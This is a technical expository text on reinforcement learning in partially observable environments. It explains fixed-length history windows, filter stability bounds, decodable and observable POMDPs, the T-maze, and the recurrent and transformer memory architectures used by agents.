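The real value is 10 once the agent has alternated for a while. An alternating agent never stays put, so nothing can fail, and its real belief approaches certainty. The window MDP undervalues this because it resets the belief to an even chance at the start of every window. Each action added to the window divides this error by ten. The policy is already right with a one-action window, so a window can be long enough for good decisions but too short for accurate values.

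### Why old information can stop mattering

The error shrinks so quickly here because the starting belief has less influence after each update. If $b$ is the probability of 1a, the update is $1 - 0.1b$ after an A and $0.1 - 0.1b$ after a B. If two agents start with different beliefs and then record the same actions, the difference between their beliefs shrinks to a tenth of its size at every step. This property is called *filter stability*, which means that beliefs that start from different priors and receive the same actions and observations grow closer over time. It has two main sources, mixing dynamics and informative sensors.

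The two-state variant gets its stability from mixing. After an A, the environment is in 1a with probability 0.9 if it started in 1a and with probability 1 if it started in 1b, so the starting state makes little difference. The *Dobrushin coefficient* measures this overlap:

$$\delta(T) = \min_{a,\,s,\,s'} \sum_{s''} \min\bigl\{T(s'' \mid s,a),\, T(s'' \mid s',a)\bigr\}$$

It is 0 if, under some action, two states have no possible next state in common, and 1 if the next state never depends on the current one. It is 1 in the original two-state example, where the last action alone determines the state, and 0.9 in the variant.

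In the tiger problem there is no mixing while the agent listens, because the tiger stays where it is, so stability comes from the sensor. Suppose one agent starts with a belief of 0.15 that the tiger is on the left and another starts with 0.5. After each has heard four more signals from the left than from the right, their beliefs are 0.995 and 0.999, because the evidence outweighs their different priors.

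An informative observation can also move beliefs further apart. If the first agent's belief is 0.03 and the second's is 0.15, a single signal from the left moves them to 0.15 and 0.5, so the gap grows from 0.12 to 0.35. Such surprising observations are rare enough that the beliefs still converge on average.

Kara and Yüksel's explicit rate combines the overlap of the transitions with the same measure for the sensor, $\delta(O)$, which is the smallest overlap between the observation probabilities of any two states:

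$$\alpha = \bigl(1-\delta(T)\bigr)\bigl(2-\delta(O)\bigr)$$

If $\alpha$ is below 1, the expected distance between the beliefs shrinks by at least this factor at each step. In the two-state variant, $\alpha = 0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$, which is exactly the rate found above. In the tiger problem, $\alpha = 1 \times 1.7$, so the test fails even though the filter is stable. The second factor accounts for surprising observations, and it grows as the sensor improves. The test can therefore detect stability that comes from mixing, but not stability that comes from a good sensor.

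### Learning on windows

Kara and Yüksel prove that Q-learning on windows converges with probability 1 to the optimal Q-function of the window MDP. The prior $b^*$ is the long-run distribution of the hidden state under the behaviour policy. The agent doesn't need to calculate it, because it enters the estimates through the data. The proof requires a behaviour policy under which the hidden state settles to a unique long-run distribution, infinitely many visits to every window-action pair, and step sizes of one over the number of visits.

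They then bound how much the learned policy loses in the real POMDP. Let $D_t$ be the expected distance between the real belief and the window's belief at the end of a window that starts at step $t$, under whichever policy makes this distance largest. (Here the distance is the sum of the absolute differences over all hidden states.) With rewards between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$, the expected loss compared with the best policy that uses the full history satisfies

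$$\text{loss} \le \frac{2\,r_{\max}}{1-\gamma} \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t D_t$$

If the filter is stable, every $D_t$ goes to zero as the window grows, and so does the loss. When $\alpha$ is below 1 and the behaviour policy can reach every hidden state from every other, the bound becomes $4\,r_{\max}\,\alpha^L/(1-\gamma)^2$. This is the first result so far that links near-optimal behaviour to a memory an agent can learn with. The behaviour policy still affects the limit through $b^*$, but the effect shrinks as $L$ grows. The guarantee covers rewards only once the first window is full.

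In the two-state variant with $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is $400 \times 0.1^L$. With a window of one action, the bound is 40, but no policy can lose more than 20, and the actual loss is zero.

The paper's experiments show a similar gap. A machine is either working or broken, and at each step the operator sees a noisy signal of its condition and decides whether to pay for a repair. The discount factor is 0.8. In one version, the sensor is right 70% of the time and the transitions overlap by 0.5, which gives $\alpha = 0.5 \times 1.4 = 0.7$. The highest possible cost per step is 4, for repairing a broken machine, so no policy can have a total discounted cost above 20. The bound on the loss is $400 \times 0.7^L$, which is 196 for $L = 2$ and drops below 20 only at $L = 9$. In the simulations, the cost fell with much shorter windows. It also fell in two other versions where $\alpha$ is above 1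 and the explicit rate gives no guarantee.

These experiments are better evidence for the direction of the theory than for the size of the remaining loss. Kara and Yüksel used the lowest cost among the windows they tried as their estimate of the optimum, so the best window has zero error by construction. The number of samples Q-learning needs grows exponentially with window length, but that growth is hard to see in a problem with only two hidden states, two observations and two actions.

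### How long the window has to be

A bound from November 2026 makes the trade-off easy to calculate. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Convergence and Regret Guarantees for Neural Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs*, assume that any two histories ending in the same window of length $L$ give beliefs no further apart than $(1-\rho)^L$, for some $\rho$ between 0 and 1. Here the distance is half the sum of absolute differences, so its maximum is 1. They start every window from the environment's initial distribution and prove that, for every history, the optimal value in the POMDP and the optimal value in the window MDP differ by at most

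$$\frac{2\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,(1-\rho)^L$$

An error in the belief distorts both the expected reward and the prediction of the next window. One such error can change the value by an amount of order $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, and errors at later steps multiply this by another factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

Take rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\rho = 0.5$, so that the largest possible value is 10 and the bound is $200 \times 0.5^L$. With two actions and two observations, there are $4^L$ full windows:

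| Window length $L$ | Value error at most | Number of windows |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.5 | 256 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 65,536 |
| 11 | 0.098 | 4,194,304 |
| 15 | 0.006 | about 1.07 billion |

The bound falls below 1 only with eight or more steps. Each further step halves the error and quadruples the size of the table. For an agent with ten observations and four actions, each further step would also halve the error but would multiply the size of the table by 40.

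The bound compares two optimal values. Kara and Yüksel's method needs a second step to bound the loss from using the window policy in the real environment, and this step doubles their bound.

The assumption is also stricter than it looks, because it must hold for every history, however unlikely. In the tiger problem, a left signal and a right signal cancel, so a window with equal numbers of each leaves the belief where it was before the window began. One earlier history may have made the agent almost sure of the left door and another almost sure of the right. The distance between the two resulting beliefs can then be arbitrarily close to 1 for any window length, so no $\rho$ satisfies the assumption. But eight signals split evenly less than 2% of the time, so the average distance that Kara and Yüksel use is small.

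*Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant, 2025) uses a stronger condition, that every action and observation must bring any two beliefs closer together by a fixed factor. In return, its bound grows more slowly as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The two-state variant meets this condition. The tiger problem does not, because the step that takes beliefs of 0.03 and 0.15 to 0.15 and 0.5 moves them farther apart.

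### When the window reveals the state

If a ball moves at constant speed, two frames determine its position and velocity exactly, so the agent needs no earlier frames. Efroni, Jin and colleagues (2022) study problems of this kind in *Provable Reinforcement Learning with a Short-Term Memory*, motivated in part by frame stacking. They call a POMDP *$m$-step decodable* if the last $m$ observations and the $m-1$ actions between them always determine the current hidden state. A function from this window to the state must exist, but the agent doesn't need to know it.

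In such a problem the window is exactly Markov, because it determines the hidden state, and the hidden state and action determine the probabilities of everything that follows. The best policy for the window MDP is therefore the best policy for the POMDP, and any algorithm for MDPs keeps its guarantee when it runs on windows. The original two-state example is 2-step decodable from its second step on, since the last action reveals the state. The variant with failures is not decodable for any $m$, because some uncertainty about the state always remains, though filter stability makes that uncertainty harmless.

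Learning can still take many samples even when the window gives an exact state. For problems with $A$ actions and $O$ observations, Efroni and colleagues show that an existing MDP algorithm finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best using a number of samples proportional to $O^m A^m/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring factors for episode length and failure probability. They also prove that some $m$-step decodable problems require on the order of $A^m/\varepsilon^2$ samples with any algorithm, so the exponential factor $A^m$ is unavoidable in the worst case.

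The factor $O^m$ would make the number of samples impractical for camera images, where $O$ is extremely large. Efroni and colleagues remove this factor by learning within a given class of candidate value functions instead of filling in a table. To test the candidates at some step, their algorithm follows its current policy until $m$ steps earlier and then acts at random. These random actions separate the contents of the window from what came before it. The number of samples then depends on $A^m$, the number of hidden states and the size of the class, but not on the number of possible images. With the 18 actions of an Atari joystick and $m = 4$, $A^m$ is about 105,000. The result requires the class to contain the optimal Q-function and a second class to be rich enough to represent the updates. Nobody can check these conditions in advance for a game.

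### Good sensors and fast planning

If sensors are good enough, a short window suffices whatever the dynamics. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, make this precise for tasks with a finite number of steps $H$ and a known model. They call a POMDP *observable* if different beliefs about the state always predict noticeably different observations. For some constant $\omega > 0$ and any two beliefs $b$ and $b'$,

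$$\sum_o \bigl|\Pr(o \mid b) - \Pr(o \mid b')\bigr| \ge \omega \sum_s \bigl|b(s) - b'(s)\bigr|$$

A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has $\omega = 0.5$. The tiger's sensor has $\omega = 0.7$. In the two-state example, both states produce X, so $\omega = 0$ and all the stability must come from mixing.

Observability requires more than a difference between every pair of states. Suppose a light is red in state 1, blue in state 2, and red or blue with equal probability in state 3. Each pair of states is distinguishable, but an even mixture of states 1 and 2 gives the same colour probabilities as state 3. Observability rules this out, so it requires at least as many possible observations as states.

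Under this condition, Golowich and colleagues prove that the expected distance between the real belief and one that starts from a uniform prior shrinks exponentially, with no assumption about the transitions. They measure this distance by the divergence between the two beliefs. A transition can't increase the divergence, and an observation reduces it on average by the divergence between the two beliefs' predictions of that observation. This argument alone gives only polynomial forgetting, which would require a window longer than the task. To reach an exponential rate, they also have to use how much the divergence varies from one observation to another.

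The length of window needed then grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size and of the accuracy required. A planner can work backwards from the last step, computing a value for each window. For $S$ hidden states, its running time is

$$H\,(OA)^{C \log(SH/\varepsilon)/\omega^4}$$

where $C$ is a constant. This is *quasipolynomial*: the exponent is a logarithm, so the time grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. It is a large improvement on the worst case, in which planning is PSPACE-complete. In practice the constants matter, and in the proof the distance shrinks by a factor of only $1 - \omega^4/2^{40}$ per step, so the guaranteed window would run to trillions of steps. The theorem shows how the required length scales. It doesn't tell anyone how many frames to stack.

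Golowich and colleagues also proved a lower bound: no planner for observable POMDPs can be substantially faster if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. The hypothesis is that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, requires exponential time. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with a faster algorithm. As Lance Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), this does not make the statements derived from the hypothesis false. But the lower bound is now unsupported, as is the companion result that planning remains hard when only pairs of states look different. The quasipolynomial algorithm is unaffected, and whether a polynomial one exists is again an open question.

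### The T-maze

A window fails completely when the agent needs a fact from before the window starts that no later observation repeats. The standard example is the T-maze, a corridor task like the one in which a three-step clock was enough. A sign at the start shows whether the prize is up or down from the junction at the far end, where the correct turn earns +1 and the wrong one −1.

Suppose the corridor has 20 cells and the agent can only walk forward until it reaches the junction. The sign is then 21 steps in the past when the agent turns. An agent whose window reaches back 21 steps earns +1 every time. If the window reaches back only 20 steps, the agent sees the same thing at the junction whichever sign it saw, so its average reward is 0, the same as with a window of one step. The reward doesn't improve gradually as the window gets longer here, so a designer who tried 4, 8 and 16 frames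 would have no hint that 22 frames, which reach back 21 steps, would solve the task.

In terms of filter stability, the real belief at the junction is certain, while the window's belief is still the even prior. The distance between them doesn't shrink at all until the window covers the whole corridor. There is no mixing because the prize never moves, and the sensors don't help because every cell looks the same for both prize positions. The maze doesn't contradict the theorems above, because it doesn't meet their conditions.

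A window long enough for the maze would be impractical in most other tasks. By the definition above, the sign fits only into a window of length 22, and with two observations and two actions, about 17.6 trillion such windows are possible. If the agent can also step backwards and explores by choosing its direction at random, it walks straight from the sign to the junction about once in two million attempts. In all other attempts, the sign has dropped out of the window by the time the agent reaches the junction.

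A window shorter than the corridor can still be enough if the agent is able to wait in the corridor. The agent can walk straight through when the sign points up and pause after every move when it points down. It can then tell from its last two actions what the sign showed, however long the corridor is. But Q-learning won't discover this strategy from random exploration, because random pauses are unrelated to the sign. A planner that solves the window MDP will miss it too, because the belief update treats past actions as carrying no information about what the agent saw before the window began.

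Other summaries of bounded size can retain the sign without such tricks. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) gives a planner that doesn't depend on filter stability. It uses "decodable" in a weaker sense than Efroni and colleagues do. A guess of the hidden state from the current observation alone must be right with at least some fixed probability, whatever the state. If the cells of the T-maze are numbered, each number leaves only two possible states, prize up or prize down, so a coin flip is right half the time.

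Their planner makes such a guess at every step. It keeps a window of recent guesses, actions and observations, and gives each guess a weight equal to the probability that it was the most recent correct one. In the T-maze, an agent that has seen the "up" sign gives no weight to any guess of "down". As old guesses leave the window, their weight passes to newer ones that agree with the sign, so the information survives long after the sign has gone. The planner needs the model to compute these weights, but unlike a plain window, they give the agent a quantity that it updates at every step and carries forward.

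## Recurrent networks: a learned running summary

Dobson and colleagues' planner carries a summary forward from step to step, but it needs a model to do so. A *recurrent neural network* learns its update rule from experience instead. Its agent state $z_t$ is a list of numbers, often several hundred of them. At each step the network computes a new list from the old one, the new observation and the last action:

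$$z_t = f_\theta(z_{t-1}, o_t, a_{t-1})$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, which training adjusts. In the simplest version,

$$z_t = \tanh(W z_{t-1} + V x_t + c)$$

where $x_t$ encodes the observation and the action as numbers, $W$, $V$ and $c$ are weights, and tanh squeezes each result into the range from −1 to 1. Further layers turn $z_t$ into Q-values or action probabilities. (Papers on recurrent networks usually call $z_t$ the "hidden state", but it is not the hidden state of the environment.)

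### The same form as Bayes filtering

The belief update takes the same kind of inputs, since $b_t = u(b_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$. A network can sometimes copy it exactly. Take the variant of the two-state example in which staying put fails 10% of the time, and let $x_t$ be +1 if the last action was A and −1 if it was B. The belief in 1a is then

$$b_t = 0.55 + 0.45\,x_t - 0.1\,b_{t-1}$$

A single unit with three weights and no tanh can compute this because the problem needs no correction step. When observations are informative, the update includes a division, which the network has to approximate.

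Ni and colleagues point out that recurrent networks are universal approximators, so a large enough one can come as close as desired to any such update. On similar grounds, *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) states that memory models can in principle resolve all forms of partial observability. Universal approximation guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. The network also feeds its own approximation errors back in at every step. In the two-state variant, an error shrinks to a tenth of its size at each step, so errors can't build up, but in the T-maze no later observation corrects an error.

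### Gates

The simple network rewrites its whole memory at every step, which makes it hard to hold anything for long. A *gated recurrent unit*, or GRU, first computes a candidate $\tilde z_t$ and then mixes it with the old memory:

$$\tilde z_t = \tanh\bigl(V x_t + W(k_t \odot z_{t-1}) + c\bigr)$$

$$z_t = (1 - g_t)\odot z_{t-1} + g_t \odot \tilde z_t$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication of two lists. The network computes both gates, $g_t$ and $k_t$, from the current input and the old memory, and their entries lie between 0 and 1. Each memory entry stays close to its old value where the update gate $g_t$ is near 0 and moves close to the candidate value where $g_t$ is near 1. The reset gate $k_t$ controls how much of the old memory goes into the candidate.

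The older *long short-term memory*, or LSTM, keeps a second list called the cell. A forget gate scales what is already in the cell, an input gate scales what the network adds, and an output gate controls how much of the cell reaches the other layers. Because forgetting and adding have separate gates, an LSTM can add new evidence without discarding any of the old. This suits the tiger problem, where the agent has to count signals.

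In the 20-cell T-maze, the agent reaches the junction 21 steps after seeing the sign. If an update gate opens at the sign and then stays at 0.01 along the corridor, 81% of the stored value survives, compared with less than one two-millionth if the gate stays at 0.5, unless the candidate state repeatedly restores the value.

### Do trained networks carry beliefs?

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, tested whether networks trained only to predict Q-values end up encoding the belief. They chose problems with known models so that they could compute the belief exactly or approximate it with a set of sampled states. They then estimated the *mutual information* between belief and memory, the number of bits one reveals about the other, by training a second network to tell matching pairs of memory and belief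 from mismatched ones. The better this network can tell them apart, the more information memory and belief must share.

The tasks were T-mazes with corridors of length 50 and 100, a 50-step maze with random slips, and two versions of a mountain hike in which the agent senses only its altitude, with noise. In one of the hikes, the agent also can't observe which way it is facing. Lambrechts and colleagues trained five kinds of recurrent cell, including the LSTM and the GRU. Mutual information and return both rose during training in all tasks, with linear correlations between the two ranging from 0.53 to 0.82. In the 50-step maze, the best networks reached about 6.5 of the belief's 6.67 bits. The LSTM did poorly there in both return and information, and at length 100 the GRU did too.

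No network with less than 5 bits reached the maximum return in either maze without slips. But the total doesn't show which information a network holds. In the shorter maze, 5.67 of the 6.67 bits are for the agent's position and one is for the sign. A network that encoded the position perfectly but lost the sign would therefore have more than 5 bits and still turn the wrong way half the time.

Lambrechts and colleagues also added variables that wandered at random and had no effect on the reward. As a GRU trained, its memory held more information about the relevant variables, which is all an information state needs, and less about the irrelevant ones. But with four irrelevant variables, the memory still held more bits about them than about the maze, because there was more to know about them. The amounts of both kinds of information also kept changing long after the policy had become optimal,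 so the update function was still changing too.

The tiger agent needs both its best estimate and its uncertainty, but a memory that contains the belief doesn't necessarily keep the two separate. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) separates them by giving the policy one set of numbers for the estimate and another for the uncertainty.

### Training through time

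The standard training method is *backpropagation through time*. It treats the network as a chain of copies, one per time step, that all share the same weights. The network runs forward along the chain and produces its outputs. The algorithm then works backwards from the errors in those outputs, using the chain rule to find how much each weight contributed in each copy, and adds up the contributions. The effect of the memory at step $j$ on an error $\ell_t$ at a later step $t$ is a product:

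$$\frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial z_j} = \frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial z_t}\,\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial z_{t-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial z_{j+1}}{\partial z_j}$$

For a single linear unit with recurrent weight $w$, each step back in time multiplies the gradient by $w$. Over 100 steps, a weight of 0.9 shrinks the gradient to about 0.00003 of its size (the vanishing gradient problem), and a weight of 1.1 multiplies it by almost 14,000 (the exploding gradient problem). Gates help because a nearly closed update gate multiplies the gradient along the direct path by a factor close to 1. At $g = 0.01$, that path still passes on 37% of the gradient after 100 steps.

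A network can also remember something perfectly while its gradient vanishes. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, describe a GRU with all gates at one half in which one unit follows

$$z_t = \tfrac12 z_{t-1} + \tfrac12 \tanh(2 z_{t-1})$$

From any positive start this unit moves to 0.957 and stays there, and from any negative start it moves to −0.957, so it could hold the T-maze sign forever. But close to either resting point, each step multiplies the gradient by 0.58, which leaves about a hundred-thousandth of it after 21 steps. The storage is reliable because small disturbances die out, but the gradient measures the effect of small disturbances, so the gradient shrinks too. Bengio, Simard and Frasconi identified this conflict in 1994. In his thesis, Lambrechts works around it with an initialisation procedure that gives the network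 many such resting points before training, and he reports that this improves learning.

Another approach is to choose recurrent weights that preserve the length of the memory vector, so that the recurrent matrix itself neither shrinks nor amplifies the gradient. *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* tests three such cells on seven tasks from POBAX, the collection introduced in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025). The best cell roughly doubled the GRU's return in a task where a rover judges rocks with a noisy sensor. In a 75-step T-maze, which tests long memory most directly, the new cells only matched the GRU. The comparison favoured the new cells, because their settings were newly tuned and they used more steps per update, while the GRU kept the benchmark's settings.

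Backpropagating through a whole episode takes a lot of computation, so most agents are trained with *truncated* backpropagation through time, which stops after a fixed number of steps. If the limit is ten steps, the network can still carry information for longer, but the gradient from an error at step 50 doesn't reach what the network stored at step 30.

### DRQN and replayed experience

Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, replaced one layer of the Atari agent DQN with an LSTM. Their agent, DRQN, sees one frame at a time and trains with truncation at ten steps. Four stacked frames already reveal the state in most Atari games, so they made the games harder by blanking each screen with probability one half. Measuring a ball's velocity requires at least two visible frames, which four frames include only 69% of the time and ten frames include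 99% of the time. On blanked Pong, they therefore compared DRQN with a DQN that stacks ten frames, so that both agents trained on the same length of history.

They tested nine games with normal screens and ten with blanked screens. Only four of the differences were statistically significant:

| Game | Screens | DRQN | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | Normal | 2,875 | 519 |
| Beam Rider | Normal | 3,269 | 6,923 |
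| Beam Rider | Half blanked | 618 | 1,686 |
| Pong | Half blanked | 12.1 | −9.9 |

Hausknecht and Stone concluded that recurrence has no systematic advantage over stacking frames. Their finding covers tasks where a short window is enough, and it is little evidence about tasks like the T-maze. However, when they trained both agents on normal screens and then tested them with some screens blanked, DRQN was more robust, keeping more of its original score at every level of blanking.

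DRQN's memory takes no past actions as input, although the two-state example shows that they can be essential. *On Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2017) added the last action to the LSTM's input.

Like DQN, DRQN trains on random samples of its stored experience, a method called *replay*. For a recurrent network, each sample has to be a sequence, and the network needs an initial memory for it. DRQN sets this memory to zeros, as if each sequence began an episode, which makes it hard to learn anything that spans more than one sequence. Replaying whole episodes in order avoids the problem, but consecutive samples are then very similar. Hausknecht and Stone tried both and found similar performance.

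The agent could instead save its memory with each observation and start from that. But training later changes the weights, so the saved memory becomes *stale*, meaning that it differs from what the current network would have computed. Suppose one unit follows $z_t = w z_{t-1} + 1$ and training lowers $w$ from 0.9 to 0.8. The saved value may be 10 when the current network would have computed 5.

*Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2019) addressed this with an agent called R2D2. The network starts from the saved memory, runs over the first part of the sequence only to refresh that memory, and trains on the rest. The first part is called the *burn-in*. In the one-unit example, ten steps of burn-in reduce the error from 5 to 0.54, and twenty reduce it to 0.06. R2D2 quadrupled the previous best result on a standard set of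 57 Atari games, though this figure compares whole agents and doesn't isolate the effect of burn-in.

Burn-in corrects errors in the saved memory only as fast as the network forgets that memory, so it works best on tasks where a window of recent observations would also work. If the sign in a T-maze appeared before the burn-in period, only the saved memory contains it, and the current weights may no longer decode it correctly.

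### Recurrent actors and critics

The policy gradient for memoryless policies also applies to a policy that acts on $z_t$ instead of $O_t$. Backpropagation through time computes the gradient with respect to the weights that produced $z_t$, and the estimate stays unbiased if the agent uses complete returns and doesn't truncate the backpropagation. *Memory-based control with recurrent neural networks* (2015) traces this approach to earlier work that trained LSTM policies.

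Complete returns are noisy, so most agents are *actor-critics*, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates their value. The critic needs a memory too, because the value depends on the history. Giving both a memory takes a lot of computation. According to *Recurrent Off-policy Baselines for Memory-based Continuous Control* (2021), a recurrent version of the popular algorithm SAC has five recurrent networks: one in the actor, two in its critics and two in slowly updated copies of the critics.

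Recurrent agents had a poor reputation, and researchers often used them as a weak baseline for methods specialised to one type of POMDP. Ni and colleagues showed that much of the weakness came from the implementation. They compared a carefully tuned recurrent agent with six specialised methods on the tasks those methods were designed for. In some tasks, a simulated robot could sense only its joint positions or only its velocities. In others, the goal or the friction changed between episodes, or the reward came long after the action that earned it. The recurrent agent matched or beat the specialised methods in 18 of 21 environments.

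The choice of learning algorithm, the inputs and the length of the training sequences could all matter a great deal. These are among the largest effects they found from changing one choice:

| Change | Task | Return before | Return after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add past rewards to the input | Walker, velocities hidden | 982 | 1,345 |
| Replace the algorithm TD3 with SAC | Ant, velocities hidden | 311 | 2,124 |
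| Shorten sequences from 64 steps to 5 | Walker, positions hidden | 121 | 264 |
| Lengthen sequences from 64 steps to 400 | Cheetah, target speed hidden | −85 | −75 |

LSTM and GRU cells usually performed about equally well. No sequence length was best everywhere, and Ni and colleagues chose the best configuration separately for each benchmark. Their agent sometimes beat an "oracle" that could see the hidden state, which they attribute to having tuned the oracle's settings for the recurrent agent. The scores therefore partly reflect tuning. In two of the environments where the agent lost, the same type of algorithm also does worse when the state is fully visible, so memory is probably not the cause of those losses.

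They also found that the actor and critic should have separate memories. With a shared one, the agent failed to learn two simple tasks, apparently because the critic's gradients swamped the actor's. A follow-up, *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (2023), found that sharing does work if only the critic's errors train the memory and the actor uses it without updating it. The 2021 paper on SAC had reached a similar solution, on the grounds that the critic must learn the value of every action and so gives the memory more to learn from.

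*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) adds another setting to the list, reporting that a small learning rate for the recurrent part is crucial for stable training. In one task, that rate was about a thirtieth of the rate for the layers above it. A plausible reason is that the memory then changes slowly enough for the value estimates to keep up, which brings the agent closer to the fixed agent state that the convergence theorem for Q-learning assumes.

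If training takes place in a simulator, the critic can access the true state even though the actor can't. *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) gives the critic both the true state and the actor's memory, so the critic needs no recurrent network. In a pursuit task, it learned faster than a recurrent critic and matched its final return. The paper proves that the policy gradient remains unbiased, which would not hold if the critic received only the actor's memory. The true state and the actor's memory are jointly Markov even when the memory has learned little, so the critic has a well-defined value to estimate.

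Recurrent agents clearly outperform memoryless ones when the current observation is poor. In *Recurrent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chemotherapy Control under Partial Observability* (2026), a recurrent version of TD3 scored 389 in a simulated treatment task with full observations and 380 with incomplete, noisy ones. Memoryless agents did nearly as well with full observations but much worse with partial ones.

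### Why training can miss a memory that would work

A network learns to remember the T-maze sign only if doing so improves its actions, and this happens only once the rest of the network uses what it remembers. Let the sign be $s = +1$ for up and $-1$ for down, and suppose that the memory at the junction is $z = ms$, where $m$ measures how well the sign has survived. The agent turns up with probability $1/(1 + e^{-kz})$, where $k$ measures how strongly it responds to its memory. A correct turn earns +1 and a wrong one −1, so the expected reward is

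$$J = \tanh(km/2)$$

and its gradients are

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial m} = \frac{k}{2}\,(1 - J^2), \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial k} = \frac{m}{2}\,(1 - J^2)$$

Storing the sign more faithfully doesn't help if the agent ignores its memory ($k = 0$), and responding to the memory doesn't help if it holds no trace of the sign ($m = 0$). At $k = m = 0$, both gradients are therefore zero and learning can't start, even though the network can represent the best policy. At $k = m = 0.01$, each gradient is about 80 times smaller than at $k = m = 1$. A GRU whose gates start near one half may be far worse off, because the direct path through 21 steps leaves $m$ below one two-millionth.

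The values along the corridor don't help either. If the agent turns correctly at the junction, walking on is worth the same whichever sign it saw, so a network can predict these values perfectly without remembering the sign. The Q-values differ between signs only at the junction. With truncation at ten steps, an error there can train the network to hold the sign over the last ten steps, but only if the sign is already in memory when those steps begin.

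The agent also has to reach the junction often enough to learn from it. Lambrechts and colleagues made their agents step right in half of all exploratory moves so that exploration would not obscure the question of memory. Seyedsalehi and colleagues note that learning the summary and the values at the same time is especially difficult when rewards are sparse.

One way around the deadlock is to leave the memory untrained. Wang and colleagues give a GRU random weights, freeze them and train only the layers around it. The random network mixes traces of many past inputs into its memory, so the trained layers receive information about the past from the start of training. In one Q-learning agent, this cut the number of trained parameters by 70%. The frozen networks recalled information over hundreds of steps. Across a broad range of tasks, they performed about as well as trained networks on most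 and modestly worse on a few. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which frozen networks failed at tasks that require counting, so a random memory doesn't always retain the information a task needs.

Good performance from a recurrent agent is therefore weak evidence that it has learned what to remember. Freezing also has a theoretical advantage, because the update function stops changing if the inputs to the frozen part are fixed too. The convergence theorem for Q-learning still doesn't apply directly, because it requires a fixed behaviour policy and a table with finitely many agent states.

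Memory may also fail to help because the problem lies elsewhere in the learning algorithm. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (Gözel, 2026) analyses a control problem with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. The best policy available to the agent has a cost only 10.4% higher than ideal control with full observation, but a standard actor-critic ends up far from that policy. Its critic fits variation caused by the unseen part of the state as sharp curvature in the value function, and this error carries over to the actor. In experiments with deep networks, changing how far ahead the agent looked helped, but giving it a memory of past observations did not.

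## Transformers and linear recurrent models

A recurrent network compresses the past at every step and permanently loses whatever its update leaves out. A *transformer*, the architecture behind large language models, keeps the past entries and combines them again at each step. This avoids having to select in advance what to store, but the computation grows with the length of the history. Linear recurrent models keep a running summary, as other recurrent networks do, with an update simple enough to train quickly and to compare directly with the belief state.

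### Attention over the history

Let $x_i$ encode the observation and previous action at step $i$, together with the position $i$ itself. From each $x_i$ the transformer computes a *query* $q_i$, a *key* $k_i$ and a *value* $v_i$, using three learned matrices. Its output at step $t$ is a weighted average of all the values so far:

$$y_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{ti}\, v_i, \qquad a_{ti} = \frac{e^{q_t \cdot k_i}}{\sum_{j \le t} e^{q_t \cdot k_j}}$$

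This operation is called *attention*. The weight $a_{ti}$ is large when the current query matches an earlier key. A full transformer computes several such averages in parallel, passes the results through a small network, and repeats this over many layers.

In the 20-cell T-maze, the history at the junction has 22 entries. If the query there scores 5 against the sign's key and 0 against the others, the sign gets 88% of the attention weight. Attention connects the sign directly to the junction, so neither the stored value nor its gradient has to pass through 21 multiplications. In a corridor of 1,500 steps, a score of 5 would give the sign only 9% of the weight, but a score of 10 would give it 94%.

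A transformer compares each entry with every earlier one, which makes about 1.1 million pairs for 1,500 steps and 100 times as many for 15,000. While acting, the agent must also store the old keys and values, and each new action takes slightly more computation than the last. Designers therefore cap the context at a fixed number of steps.

With that cap, the agent state is a window again. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* likewise treats transformer policies as having a limited context and recurrent policies as having an unlimited one. Once a T-maze sign drops out of the context, the transformer can't recover it, however good its attention is. If the whole episode fits in the context, the transformer's input is the full history, which is Markov. But the agent acts on the output $y_t$, and training doesn't guarantee that $y_t$ contains everything relevant.

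### Getting a transformer to learn

Early transformer agents often did no better than random ones. *Stabilizing Transformers for Reinforcement Learning* (Parisotto, Song and colleagues, 2019) introduced a version that trains reliably, the Gated Transformer-XL (GTrXL). Each of its layers can also attend to stored outputs of the layer below from the previous 512 steps. Each layer therefore extends the memory by 512 steps, so with 12 layers the output can depend on inputs up to 6,144 steps old, but no older. Training treats the stored outputs as constants, so gradients stop there, much as in truncated backpropagation.

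Parisotto and colleagues achieved the improvement with two changes. In the original design, each layer adds its result to its input and then normalises the sum, which alters the signal at every layer. They moved the normalisation so that the input could pass straight through, and they replaced the addition with a GRU-like gate that initially lets in little of the layer's result. The agent therefore starts out almost memoryless. They reasoned that a robot, for example, has to learn to walk before it can use memories of where it has walked.

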